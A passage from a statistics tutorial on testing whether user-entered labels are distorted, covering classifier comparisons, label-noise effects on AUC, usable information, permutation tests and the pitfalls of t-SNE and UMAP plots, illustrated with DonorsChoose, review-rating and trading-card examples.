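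Such an audit has to cover the same site and period as the labels, since motives and rules differ across sites and over time. The 5% noise rate that Nemoto and Jain cite for ordinary data is an average, so a particular field can be noisier, especially one where users gain from false labels.

Under strong assumptions, a limit can also be estimated from the data. Diochnos describes a procedure for uniform noise that requires one of the candidate classifiers to be perfect. A perfect classifier disagrees with the recorded labels only when they are wrong, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates estimates the noise rate. The procedure tries limits of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, each with a larger sample, until the lowest disagreement rate is below the limit by a set margin. With the 30% disagreement in the sleeve example and enough data, it would reject 1/4 and stop at 3/8.

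This fails badly if users agree on the same false label. If half the cards are in "good" condition and every seller calls them "mint", half the labels are wrong. A classifier could still match every label, and the procedure would stop at 1/4.

### Whether the best-looking classifier is the best

Researchers can sometimes compare classifiers without knowing the noise rate η. If there are two classes, the noise is uniform and η is below one half, ranking classifiers by how often they disagree with the noisy labels puts them in the right order. A classifier with true error rate *R* disagrees with a label when the classifier is wrong and the label is right, with probability (1 − η)*R*, or when the classifier is right and the label is wrong, with probability η(1 − *R*). The sum is η + (1 − 2η)*R*, which rises with *R* because 1 − 2η is positive when η is below one half.

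Label noise shrinks the differences between classifiers. With 40% noise, a five-point difference in true error becomes a one-point difference in disagreement with the labels. According to Diochnos's formula, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate, so 40% noise requires 25 times as many examples as no noise.

One-sided exaggeration can change which classifier looks best. If sellers call 30% of cards that aren't mint "mint", a card with a 29% chance of being mint has about a 50% chance of getting that label. A classifier that matches the recorded labels as often as possible will then predict "mint" for cards that probably aren't. Blanchard and colleagues show that this kind of noise preserves the order of items by their probability of belonging to a class. This matters for AUC, which depends only on order.

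Distortion that depends on features can change the order of the classifiers. The good cards with blurred photos change it because most of their labels are wrong, but the order can change even if fewer than half the labels are wrong for every kind of card. A perfect classifier would then still have the lowest disagreement rate, but a mistake raises the rate less where labels are less reliable. Suppose one classifier is wrong about 10% of all cards, all in a group where 10% of labels are wrong. Its mistakes raise its disagreement rate by 8 points. Another is wrong about 15% of all cards, all in a group where 40% of labels are wrong. Its mistakes add only 3 points, so it gets the better score despite being less accurate.

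### Questions to settle before running a check

1. Could an expert work out the true class from the recorded features? If not, even honest labels will be hard to predict.
2. Could most users be changing their labels in the same way? If so, the researcher needs outside figures for how common each class should be.
3. Are there any items whose true class is certain, and would users be as likely to give them a false label as any other item?
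4. Does any item have labels from several people with different interests?
5. Is there an audit that limits the noise rate for this site and period?
6. What result would honest labels give? If honest labels on ambiguous items would give the same result as distorted ones, the check can't tell them apart.

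## Compare how well a classifier predicts each label field

If users enter wrong labels roughly at random, a classifier will struggle to predict them, because nothing in the items shows which labels are wrong. For their first check, Nemoto and Jain therefore train one classifier for each label field in a dataset and treat an unusually low score as a sign of distortion. On the card website, a researcher would check whether a classifier predicts the condition field much worse than the team field.

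The comparison takes little work, but the results can mislead because honest labels are sometimes hard to predict and distorted ones are sometimes easy. Most of the effort should therefore go into finding out why one field scored lower than another.

### Setting up the comparison

Only the labels should differ between the classifiers, so everything else has to stay the same:

1. Choose the suspect field and at least one reference field.
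2. Keep only the items that have a label in every field.
3. Delete any text that simply repeats a label, such as a title to which the site automatically adds the word "mint".
4. Divide the items into a training set and a test set once, and use that division for every field.
5. Train the same kind of classifier on each field, with the same features and settings.
6. Compare each score with what guessing would achieve.

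The split should put all of a user's items in either the training set or the test set. Suppose a seller with 500 listings ends every description with the same sentence and calls every card "mint". If both sets contain some of those listings, the classifier can recognize the sentence and predict "mint" without learning anything about cards.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, developed a test for this problem using data from a Parkinson's disease study in which each participant contributed many records. They shuffled the diagnoses among the participants but gave all of a person's records the same new diagnosis. This removes any real link between the records and the disease, so a classifier that still gets an AUC well above 0.5 must be recognizing people. The median AUC over many shuffles measures how much this recognition contributes.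 When each person's records are all in the training set or all in the test set, the shuffled scores center on 0.5. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also discuss the objection that, if people differ greatly, the training set from such a split may not resemble the test set, and the classifier will look worse than it is.

Nemoto and Jain don't mention grouping projects by teacher or school. Projects from one school usually have the same poverty level, so their classifier may have learned to recognize some schools, which would have raised its poverty score. It may also have recognized teachers who always teach the same grade, so the effect on the gap between the fields is unclear.

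Guessing works better in some fields than in others. If the most common class makes up a share *p* of the labels, always guessing it gives that class a recall of 1, a precision of *p* and an F1 of 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*). The other classes get an F1 of zero, so the macro-F1 for *M* classes is 2*p* ÷ (*M*(1 + *p*)). Guessing each class at random, as often as it occurs, gives each class an F1 equal to its share. The macro-F1 is then 1 ÷ *M*, which is never lower than the macro-F1 from always guessing the most common class.

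### The DonorsChoose scores

Nemoto and Jain predicted three fields from each project's title, short description, need statement and essay. They used projects with 2,500 to 4,000 characters of text and represented each text by its word pairs, giving more weight to pairs that few other texts contain. There were 7,252,774 different pairs. Their classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM), gives each pair a weight for or against a class and adds up the weights. They used cross-validation to choose one setting for all three fields.

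| Field | Classes | Share of largest class | Macro-F1 from always guessing it | Macro-F1 from guessing in proportion | Classifier's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty level | 4 | 59% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Grade level | 4 | 32% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Subject area | 7 | 40% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.76 |

The results for each class show where the poverty classifier had trouble:

| Class | Share of projects | Recall | Precision |
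|---|---|---|---|
| Highest poverty | 59% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| High poverty | 24% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Moderate poverty | 14% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Low poverty | 3% | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Grades PreK–2 | 32% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Grades 3–5 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Grades 6–8 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Grades 9–12 | 18% | 0.89 | 0.87 |

In the subject field, recall ranged from 0.44 for applied learning to 0.88 for literacy and language.

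These figures imply that the classifier got about 70% of poverty levels right, compared with 59% for always guessing "highest". It got about 84% of grade levels right, compared with 32% for guessing, and about 81% of subject areas, compared with 40%. So it avoided about a quarter of the mistakes that guessing would make on poverty level, three quarters on grade level and two thirds on subject area.

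Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The class counts it lists for the training set sum to 160,559 for each field, but it gives the set's size as 101,836. Adding the 39,318 test projects brings the total to only 141,154. The guessing scores above are approximate because they depend on the class shares. The F1 scores for the two largest subjects are also lower than their recall and precision imply. Correcting them gives an average of 0.75, close to the 0.76 that Nemoto and Jain report. None of these discrepancies comes close to explaining the 0.30 gap between poverty level and grade level.

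Nemoto and Jain call such a gap a useful clue but not enough to decide that a field is subjective, since their poverty classifier beat random guessing. The platform very likely set the poverty levels, so the gap probably has causes other than teachers' dishonesty.

### How wrong labels change AUC

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give an exact formula for the effect of wrong labels on AUC. It applies to two classes when the errors within each true class don't depend on the items' features. Let α be the share of recorded "mint" labels that are wrong, and β the share of recorded "not mint" labels that are wrong. (The previous section's *a* and *b* were different. They gave the chance that a seller would mislabel a card of each true condition.) Then

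recorded AUC = (1 − α − β) × clean AUC + (α + β)/2

where the clean AUC is the score that the same classifier would get against the true labels.

AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher mint score to a random card recorded as "mint" than to a random card recorded as "not mint".

| Which labels are wrong | Probability | Chance that the first card scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − α)(1 − β) | Clean AUC |
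| Only "mint" | α(1 − β) | 1/2 |
| Only "not mint" | (1 − α)β | 1/2 |
| Both | αβ | 1 − clean AUC |

If exactly one label is wrong, both cards have the same true condition, so each is equally likely to score higher. If both are wrong, each card's true condition is the one on the other card's label. Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the products gives the formula.

Suppose the clean AUC is 0.90. If 20% of the labels in each recorded class are wrong, the recorded AUC is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 = 0.74. The recorded AUC is also 0.74 if 40% of the "mint" labels are wrong and all the "not mint" labels are right. For a given clean AUC, the recorded AUC depends only on the sum of α and β, so it can't distinguish random slips from one-sided exaggeration. A recorded AUC of 0.74 could also come from correct labels and a classifier whose clean AUC is 0.74.

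The same rate of exaggeration also does more damage when the valuable class is rare. Suppose sellers label 30% of their non-mint cards "mint". If half of all cards are truly mint, 23% of the "mint" labels are wrong, and an AUC of 0.90 falls to 0.81. If only a tenth are mint, 73% of the "mint" labels are wrong, and the AUC falls to 0.61.

Under the formula, even a perfect classifier can't get a recorded AUC above 1 − (α + β)/2, so a recorded AUC of 0.90 means α + β is at most 0.2. This limit holds only if the errors don't depend on the features.

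Menon and colleagues prove the same formula for balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates, and present evidence that few other measures can be converted this way. Macro-F1 has no such conversion, so Nemoto and Jain's 0.54 can't be turned into a noise rate. Poverty level also has four classes rather than two. Comparing "highest" with the other three combined would allow an AUC, but if most schools falsely labeled "highest" were actually "high", the errors would depend on features and the formula would fail.

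*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, proves a result for a broad class of noise that depends on features. Given enough data, a method that learns to rank the recorded labels as well as possible will also rank the true labels as well as possible. This is useful for training a good classifier, but it doesn't show how much the noise has lowered a field's score.

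### Uneven class sizes

A classifier trained to make as few mistakes as possible will favor common classes. Because 59% of projects are labeled "highest" and under 3% are labeled "low", this reduces recall for the rarer levels, which lowers macro-F1.

Nemoto and Jain point out that the classifier did better on rare subjects than on "low poverty". Health and sports has only 4% of projects, but its recall was 0.81. Recall was also lower for "high poverty" (0.43) than for grades 6–8 (0.73), even though there are more "high poverty" projects, so a shortage of examples isn't the whole explanation. However, the classifier has to choose between "high poverty" and a class more than twice its size, which isn't the case for grades 6–8.

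A researcher can remove the difference by sampling the same number of projects from every class. The smallest poverty level has 4,305 projects, so they could draw 4,305 from each poverty level and each grade band, although the two samples would contain different projects. Alternatively, they could discard projects until the grade bands were as uneven as the poverty levels, which would leave about 87,000. If the grade score then fell from 0.84 to 0.75, uneven classes could account for about 9 points of the 30-point gap. It also helps to report AUC or balanced error, since neither changes just because one class is more common.

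### Ordered classes and the star ratings

Neighboring classes on a scale are hard to tell apart even when every label is correct. On the platform's scale, a school where 39% of students qualify for subsidized lunch is "moderate" and one with 40% is "high", but teachers at the two schools could easily write the same appeal. Grade level has the same problem. Its two middle bands, which each have two neighbors, had lower recall than the bands at the ends.

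The effect is clearest in Nemoto and Jain's tests on star ratings. They trained the same kind of classifier to predict one to five stars from review text, using Amazon's 568,454 food reviews and a random sample of 300,000 Yelp reviews, after excluding unusually long reviews. Macro-F1 was 0.71 for Amazon and 0.55 for Yelp, compared with 0.20 for guessing each rating in proportion to its frequency. Most mistakes were between nearby ratings. In both datasets, the classifier predicted five stars for more than 40% of four-star reviews. It also predicted one star for 36% of two-star reviews and four stars for 33% of three-star reviews, but Nemoto and Jain don't say which dataset these figures come from.

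They interpret this as evidence that ratings are subjective, which it is in the sense that one customer's four stars may be another's five. But it isn't evidence that anybody misreported an opinion. Someone paid to praise a bad restaurant would presumably write a glowing review to go with the five stars, and the classifier would predict that label easily.

Nemoto and Jain also had no reference field for either set of reviews, so they could only compare the scores with those from DonorsChoose, which has different texts and different numbers of classes. Amazon's supposedly subjective ratings were almost as predictable as DonorsChoose's supposedly objective subject areas.

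For ordered fields, it helps to record how far off each prediction is, or to train a classifier on only the two extreme classes. If a classifier separates one-star from five-star reviews well but confuses four with five, much of the low score probably comes from the difficulty of telling neighboring classes apart. If it often confuses the extremes, the labels are more suspect.

### Texts with little information about the label

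A teacher who asks for books for "my third graders" has practically stated the grade level. Teachers have less reason to mention how many of their students qualify for subsidized lunch, since the platform already displays the poverty level. Poverty labels could therefore be hard to predict from the text even if they are accurate.

One way to compare label fields is to measure usable information, which is how much a particular kind of model can learn about the label from the text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains "usable" with the example of translating an English sentence into French. Encrypting the sentence doesn't remove any information about the translation, but makes it much harder for a model to use.

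Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, calculate it by training two models. One sees the text, and the other sees an empty text, so it can learn only how common each label is. For each test item, they take the probability that each model gives the recorded label and convert it to bits, as −log₂ of the probability. The usable information is

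average bits without the text − average bits with the text

In the sleeve example from the previous section, half of all labels are "mint", so a model with no input needs 1 bit per label. A model given the sleeve assigns a probability of 70% to the more common label for that sleeve and needs 0.88 bits on average, so the sleeve provides 0.12 bits per label.

If the text and label are unrelated, the usable information is zero however common the largest class is, whereas a classifier that always guesses "highest" can still have high accuracy. But uneven classes also lower the maximum usable information. Given the class shares, the maximum is 1.48 bits per project for poverty level and 1.95 for grade level, so it is fairer to divide each result by its field's maximum. The models also need the same stopping rule. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that too much training sharply reduced usable information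 but barely changed accuracy, because the models became less certain of the correct labels before they started getting them wrong.

Usable information can be low because of the texts or the labels. To find out which, a researcher needs trustworthy labels for the same field. For DonorsChoose, they could train the same classifier on the same texts, but take each school's level from official lunch figures. If the classifier did equally badly, the texts would be the problem. On the card website, they could use cards that professionals have graded, if those cards resemble the others. A rougher test is to hide the labels and see how well people can guess them from the text.

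### Weak models and small datasets

The choice of features can make a field look much noisier than it is. Nemoto and Jain repeated their comparison with Doc2Vec, which turns each text into an embedding of 300 numbers. With the version they selected, scores fell from 0.54 to 0.31 for poverty level, from 0.84 to 0.69 for grade level, and from 0.76 to 0.69 for subject area. With another version, poverty level scored only 0.24, about the same as guessing labels in proportion to their frequency. Someone who had tried only those features might have concluded that the poverty labels were random.

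A learning curve shows whether the classifier has had enough data. The researcher trains it on, say, 1,000, 10,000, and 100,000 items, and plots its score each time on the same test set. If the score is still rising at the end, it is too early to compare the fields. If it has leveled off, more data won't help much, and the next step is to try a stronger model. A slow rise is not a sign of honest labels, because random noise also increases the number of examples the classifier needs.

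Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, estimate the highest AUC that any model could achieve. For two classes, let η be the chance that an item's label is "mint" given its features, and θ the overall share of "mint" labels. If η and η′ are the chances for two items drawn at random, then

best AUC = 1 − average of min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)} ÷ (2θ(1 − θ))

In the sleeve example, η is 0.7 for sleeved cards and 0.3 for loose ones. Two cards of the same kind give a minimum of 0.21, and two of different kinds give 0.09, so the average is 0.15 and the best AUC is 0.70. If a classifier scores 0.69 on those cards, a larger model using the same feature won't do much better.

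Nobody knows η, the chance of a recorded "mint" label, for real listings, but Ushio and colleagues show that rough estimates can be enough if they put the items in the right order. A researcher could ask ten collectors whether they would call each listing mint, then fit a rising curve that converts the number of yes votes into an estimate of η. If the best possible AUC under these estimates is close to the classifier's own, a better model would improve the predictions little. This comparison doesn't show whether the labels are honest, because the best AUC in the sleeve example is 0.70 whether the sellers are honest or make random mistakes.

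### Testing whether a score could be chance

With a small dataset, a classifier may beat the guessing baseline by luck. A permutation test checks for this by shuffling the labels among the items and repeating the analysis. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this test as a way to find out whether a classifier has found a real class structure.

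The shuffling has to come before any training. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that shuffling only the test labels shows whether one particular classifier beats chance. Retraining after each shuffle shows whether the whole procedure can find anything better than chance. A recent example is *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026), which repeated everything, including the choice of settings, on 200 shuffled versions of the outcomes. It used the formula

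*p* = (number of shuffled runs that score at least as high + 1) ÷ (number of shuffled runs + 1)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible *p* is 1/201, or 0.005. Suppose a classifier predicts card condition with an AUC of 0.58, and 3 of 200 shuffled runs score at least as high. Then *p* is 4/201, or 0.02, so chance alone would seldom produce a score that high.

A low *p* shows only that the labels are somehow related to the features. In a dataset as large as DonorsChoose, almost any field would have a low *p*, even one with mostly wrong labels. A high *p* doesn't prove that the labels are random, because the classifier may be too weak to find the relationship. To test the gap between two fields, a researcher can draw random samples of users, with replacement, and recalculate both scores on each sample. If the suspect field almost always scores lower, the gap isn't just due to chance.

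### Adding noise to the reference field

Researchers can measure how label noise affects their classifier by adding known amounts of it to labels they trust. They change 5% of the labels in the reference field, then 10%, 20% and so on, retraining and scoring the classifier each time. Plotting the scores gives a noise-injection curve, which shows how much noise would lower the reference field's score to that of the suspect field.

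In *Using Machine Learning for Discovery in Synoptic Survey Imaging*, Brink, Richards and colleagues (2012) used 78,448 telescope detections labeled as real objects or artifacts. They flipped between 0.1% and 15% of the labels, first in the training data and then in the test data. Flipping up to about 10% of the training labels made almost no difference, and the classifier still missed about 13% of real objects when set to let through 1% of artifacts. Flipping test labels made the measured result worse, even though the classifier was no worse than before. Users mislabel both training and test items, so a researcher simulating their errors should change labels in both.

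The expected fall in AUC provides a check on the curve. Ushio and colleagues prove that, for two classes, replacing a share ν of labels with random ones drawn in the field's usual proportions changes the best possible AUC from A to (1 − ν) × A + ν/2. For example, replacing 40% of the labels would lower a best possible AUC of 0.90 to 0.74. If a classifier's AUC falls much faster than this, the noise is probably also interfering with its training.

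The result is difficult to interpret. The grade classifier is right about 84% of the time. Suppose uniform noise changes a share τ of the grade labels and the classifier's predictions stay the same. Its accuracy is then roughly 0.84(1 − τ) + 0.05τ, where the second term covers labels that change to what the classifier wrongly predicted. This falls to 0.54, the score for poverty level, when τ is about 38%. (Accuracy and macro-F1 are close for grade level because its classes are similar in size.) Someone who assumed the two fields were otherwise alike would conclude that 38% of the poverty levels were wrong, when teachers probably distorted none of them.

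The curve is therefore informative only if the reference field would be about as predictable as the suspect field if both were labeled correctly. The noise should also resemble the suspected distortion. If sellers exaggerate, the researcher should move labels up the scale instead of changing them at random, and perhaps do so more often for items whose false labels are hard to dispute.

### Distorted labels that are easy to predict

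Nemoto and Jain take their high scores as evidence that objective fields are as reliable as expert labels, but they did not train a classifier on expert labels for comparison. A high score shows only that the labels follow a pattern the classifier can learn, and distorted labels can also follow such a pattern.

Suppose every card in a group is in good condition and half of the cards have blurred photos. As in the earlier example, sellers call 10% of the sharply photographed cards and 70% of the blurred ones "mint". Blurred photos then make up 87.5% of the cards recorded as "mint" and 25% of those recorded as "good". A classifier that predicts the label from blur alone gets an AUC of 0.81, even though every card is in the same condition and every "mint" label is false.

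The text can cause the same problem, because the person who chose the label usually also wrote the description. A seller who falsely selects "mint" is likely to write "pristine" or "perfect corners". The classifier will show that the text and label agree, but not whether either matches the card.

Classifiers can sometimes expose a consistent mistake. *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski, 2020) gives the example of a labeler who thinks geese are ducks. If most people label geese correctly, the classifier will predict "goose" for the birds this person labeled "duck", and the disagreements will be concentrated in one pair of classes. This works only if most labels are right, so it would fail for the good cards with blurred photos.

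A high score can also come from a narrow set of clues. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (*Data Checklist*, 2024) measured usable information in tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Whole tweets provided 0.649 bits about the label, and a list of offensive words alone provided 0.563, so the labels were predictable mainly from individual words. In preference datasets, where each label marks the preferred one of two text responses, they found that the difference in length was a common clue. Labels like these can be easy to predict partly because the people who gave them shared a bias.

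Their method can show whether a classifier depends on one suspicious feature, such as the asking price on the card website. The researcher trains one model on the price alone and another on the price and the rest of the listing, then subtracts the first model's usable information from the second's. If the difference is close to zero, the photo and description add almost nothing, and the classifier may have scored well just because sellers charge more for cards they call "mint".

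## Plot the embeddings and read the plot with care

For their second check, Nemoto and Jain turn each text into an embedding, plot the embeddings in two dimensions so that similar texts land close together, and color each point by its label. They treat the labels as consistent if the colors form separate patches, and take mixed colors as a sign of a subjective field. On the card website, a researcher would plot the sellers' descriptions once, color the points by team and then by condition, and compare the two colorings.

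These plots are good for finding things to investigate, but they are weak evidence that a field is distorted, because accurate labels also look mixed whenever the embedding or the plot has lost the information that distinguishes the classes.

### Turning a text into a vector

Nemoto and Jain used Doc2Vec, which learns embeddings by predicting words, without using the labels. Each document starts with a list of 300 random numbers. A small neural network uses the list to predict which words the document contains, and training adjusts both the network and the list to improve the predictions. Documents with similar vocabulary end up with similar lists. This version of Doc2Vec is called DBOW ("distributed bag of words"). In the other version, DM ("distributed memory"), the network also uses the surrounding words to predict each word.

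They trained both on the full set of DonorsChoose texts, ignoring words that appeared fewer than ten times. They chose DBOW because classifiers generally did better with it. Joining the two lists raised the poverty score only from 0.31 to 0.33, and they didn't think that gain justified the extra length.

Doc2Vec represents each text as a list of numbers that helps predict the text's words, so the list mostly captures what the text is about. Doc2Vec will probably place two descriptions of the same player's cards close together, even if one says "flawless" and the other says "creased", because they share most of their words.

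### How t-SNE arranges the points

To get from 300 numbers to two coordinates, Nemoto and Jain used t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding. It tries to keep each item's nearest neighbors close to it on the page. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) set out the calculation in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*:

1. **Turn distances into neighbor probabilities.** If *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between items *i* and *j* in the full embedding, the probability that *i* would pick *j* as its neighbor is

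   *p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*dᵢⱼ*² ÷ 2σ*ᵢ*²) ÷ Σ*ₖ* exp(−*dᵢₖ*² ÷ 2σ*ᵢ*²)

   Suppose a card has three others at distances of 1, 2 and 3. With σ = 1, the probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%.

2. **Set σ for each item.** The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbors that count. Formally, it is 2 to the power of the entropy of an item's neighbor probabilities, measured in bits. In the example it is 1.7. t-SNE adjusts each item's σ until every item has the chosen perplexity, so σ is small where items are crowded and large where they are sparse.

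3. **Combine the two directions.** For *n* items, *Pᵢⱼ* = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) ÷ 2*n*.

4. **Do a similar calculation for the page.** If *rᵢⱼ* is the distance between two points on the page, *Qᵢⱼ* is 1 ÷ (1 + *rᵢⱼ*²), divided by the sum of that quantity over all pairs. This falls more slowly with distance than the formula in step 1, which gives moderately similar items room to spread out.

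5. **Move the points until *Q* resembles *P*.** t-SNE minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *Pᵢⱼ* log(*Pᵢⱼ* ÷ *Qᵢⱼ*), by making many small adjustments. The penalty is heavy for drawing close neighbors far apart and light for drawing unrelated items close together. The process stops at a layout that small moves can't improve, which may not be the best one, so different starting positions can lead to different plots.

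UMAP, a newer method, links each item to its nearest neighbors, 15 by default. It then pulls linked points together and pushes points apart whether or not they are linked. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), t-SNE works in much the same way, and the main difference is that UMAP pulls harder. UMAP therefore produces tighter, more distinct-looking clusters than t-SNE from the same data.

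### What distances and sizes don't mean

Because σ adapts to each item, a tight group and a loose one can take up similar areas on the page. De Bodt and colleagues warn that distances between clusters in these plots don't indicate distances in the data. Their example is a plot of human genomes, in which a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. Similarly, a card on the border between good and mint might appear well inside a cluster of mint cards.

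Even the existence of a gap in the plot can mislead. Suppose we add 100 to every squared distance in the example above. The distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, so the third card is now only 4% farther away than the first. But the probabilities are still 81%, 18% and 1%, because the extra 100 cancels out in step 1. Bergam and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every squared distance never changes the t-SNE plot. Any plot with clear clusters could therefore have come from data in which the clusters barely differ. For a dataset of genetic measurements from 2,638 cells, they built a second dataset with much weaker clusters and an almost indistinguishable plot.

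Real clusters can also disappear from a plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups, each with 2,000 measurements per point, and t-SNE showed both groups. They then added one point at the average of all the others. It became the nearest neighbor of most of them, and the plot no longer showed the clusters. Adding 220 such points to a set of 2,225 BBC news articles halved a standard measure of how well the plot separated the five topics. Generic listings might have a similar effect on a plot of card descriptions.

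Researchers disagree about whether t-SNE and UMAP plots are reliable for spotting outliers. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) call both methods suitable, partly because people in a user study did better with them than with alternatives. But Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show how extreme an outlier is. When they plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA), which plots data along the directions in which it varies most, kept most of the fraudulent users separate. Someone looking for dishonest sellers should give the fraud example more weight than the user study and look for outliers in the full embedding.

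UMAP has some of the same problems. In Bergam and colleagues' tests, its plots of the real cells and the weakly clustered imitation also looked alike. It was less sensitive to a single added point, but adding several could still change the shape of its clusters considerably.

### Nemoto and Jain's plots

Nemoto and Jain plotted 20,000 randomly chosen projects with a perplexity of 145. They saw several groups when they colored the points by grade level or subject area, but none when they colored them by poverty level. In their view, this confirmed their hypothesis that subjective fields are less consistent.

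The poverty plot could hardly have looked any different, because the vectors had already lost most of the information about poverty. Replacing word pairs with Doc2Vec vectors cut the poverty classifier's lead over guessing from 0.29 to 0.06 in macro-F1, a loss of about four fifths, even before t-SNE reduced the vectors from 300 dimensions to two. The grade classifier lost only a quarter of its lead.

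The plot can't show all the information in the embeddings. It groups projects by whatever makes their texts most alike, which is probably the subject and the age of the students. If poverty has only a small effect on the wording, projects from rich and poor schools that both want books for third graders will appear side by side, even if their labels are accurate.

The class sizes also make patches harder to see. If the sample resembled the rest of the data, about 11,800 of the 20,000 points were "highest poverty" and only about 540 were "low poverty". A class that small can be hidden when a larger one is drawn over it. De Bodt and colleagues recommend drawing the larger groups first or randomizing the order.

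For the star ratings, Nemoto and Jain trained Doc2Vec on about 7 million Amazon and Yelp reviews together. They used DM, which had done worse than the other version on DonorsChoose, and set the perplexity to 50 for Amazon and 20 for Yelp. Most of the ratings were mixed together, although one plot had a cluster of one-star reviews. They took this as further evidence of inconsistency. But their word-pair classifier had predicted the Amazon ratings fairly well, so the reviews contained a lot of information about the ratings that the plot didn't show. The embedding probably puts a coffee review near other coffee reviews, whether or not the customer liked the coffee.

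Because the embedding and settings had changed, the plots also aren't comparable with the DonorsChoose ones.

Jeon and colleagues say t-SNE and UMAP are unsuitable for judging how well colored classes separate, since both exaggerate the gaps between classes. They accept that the plots can show how mixed the classes are, which is closer to what Nemoto and Jain wanted to know. But a plot can only show mixing that is present in the vectors used to make it.

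Nemoto and Jain's reliance on such a plot is common. Of the 136 papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, reports that researchers often use these plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations.

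### Classes that a classifier can separate but a plot can't

In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) compared plots with classifiers. They took sentences that people had rated for complexity, divided them into equal groups of complex and simple sentences, and used the language model BERT to convert each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. BERT has 12 layers, and each layer produces a different vector for the same sentence.

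A small neural network classified 86% of the sentences correctly using one set of vectors from the second layer, and the two classes formed visible clusters in a t-SNE plot of those vectors. With another set from the last layer, accuracy was 83%, but the plot had no clusters. A baseline that used only word frequencies was about 48% accurate. Someone who saw only the second plot would have wrongly concluded that the labels were unrelated to the vectors.

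The classifier may have been detecting length, since the complex English sentences averaged about 25 words and the simple ones about 14. If so, it is a poor test of whether BERT represents complexity. Even then, the vectors contained enough information to separate the classes, and the plot did not show this.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also made clusters appear where there had been none. They began with 461 ambiguous and 461 unambiguous sentences, which looked mixed in the plot. They found the two sentences from opposite classes that were farthest apart, then kept only the sentences closest to their own class's extreme or farthest from the other's. When they plotted the remaining half, the classes formed separate clusters. A researcher who removes "unclear" items before plotting could create such clusters by accident.

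If the method never used the labels and nobody selected the items by label, clear patches of color in a large dataset mean that the labels are related to the vectors. The absence of patches is very weak evidence that they are unrelated.

### Newer text embeddings

Language models now produce much better embeddings than Doc2Vec, but plots of them have similar limits. De Bodt and colleagues embedded 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia with a language model. Both t-SNE and UMAP produced clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. PCA produced a fuzzy cloud because its two axes captured less than 7% of the variation. With a model like this, DonorsChoose projects would probably still group by subject, even if the vectors contained more information about poverty.

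Two texts can be close together in an embedding without sharing the property a label describes. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) found that the geometry of sentence embeddings did not predict how well they performed on a variety of tasks. De Bodt and colleagues add that a pretrained model brings its own biases into the data. A researcher therefore has to check each embedding against the relevant label field before plotting.

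### A safer routine

1. Train one classifier on the vectors and another on the words. If the vectors do much worse, try a different embedding before plotting anything.
2. Make the plot without using the labels, and add the colors afterwards.
3. Repeat it with several random seeds, which change the starting positions, and with several perplexities. Try UMAP and PCA too.
4. Repeat it with slightly altered data.
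5. Color the points by the reference field, the user and the date as well as by the suspect field.
6. Compare the real plot with plots of shuffled labels.
7. Test any pattern outside the plot, for example by measuring how often neighbors in the full embedding share a label.

The second step rules out methods such as linear discriminant analysis, which finds the view that best separates the classes. Slides from a statistics course by CUSO (2015), a network of Swiss universities, cast doubt on a plot of this kind that showed four types of wasp as separate groups. With 40 measurements for each of only 48 wasps, the method can make almost any grouping look distinct, even a random one.

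The fourth step is necessary because a misleading plot can look nearly the same in every run. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP repeatedly on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On some, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. But on a featureless cloud of random points, UMAP kept producing nearly the same plot, with dense and sparse areas that meant nothing. Someone who had tried a dozen seeds would have thought these areas were real. Adding 1% or 5% random noise to the data before each run, then plotting each point at its median position, reduced the problem without making the plots much worse by other measures. Leaving out a random part of the data in each run is another option.

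### Hiding the real plot among shuffled ones

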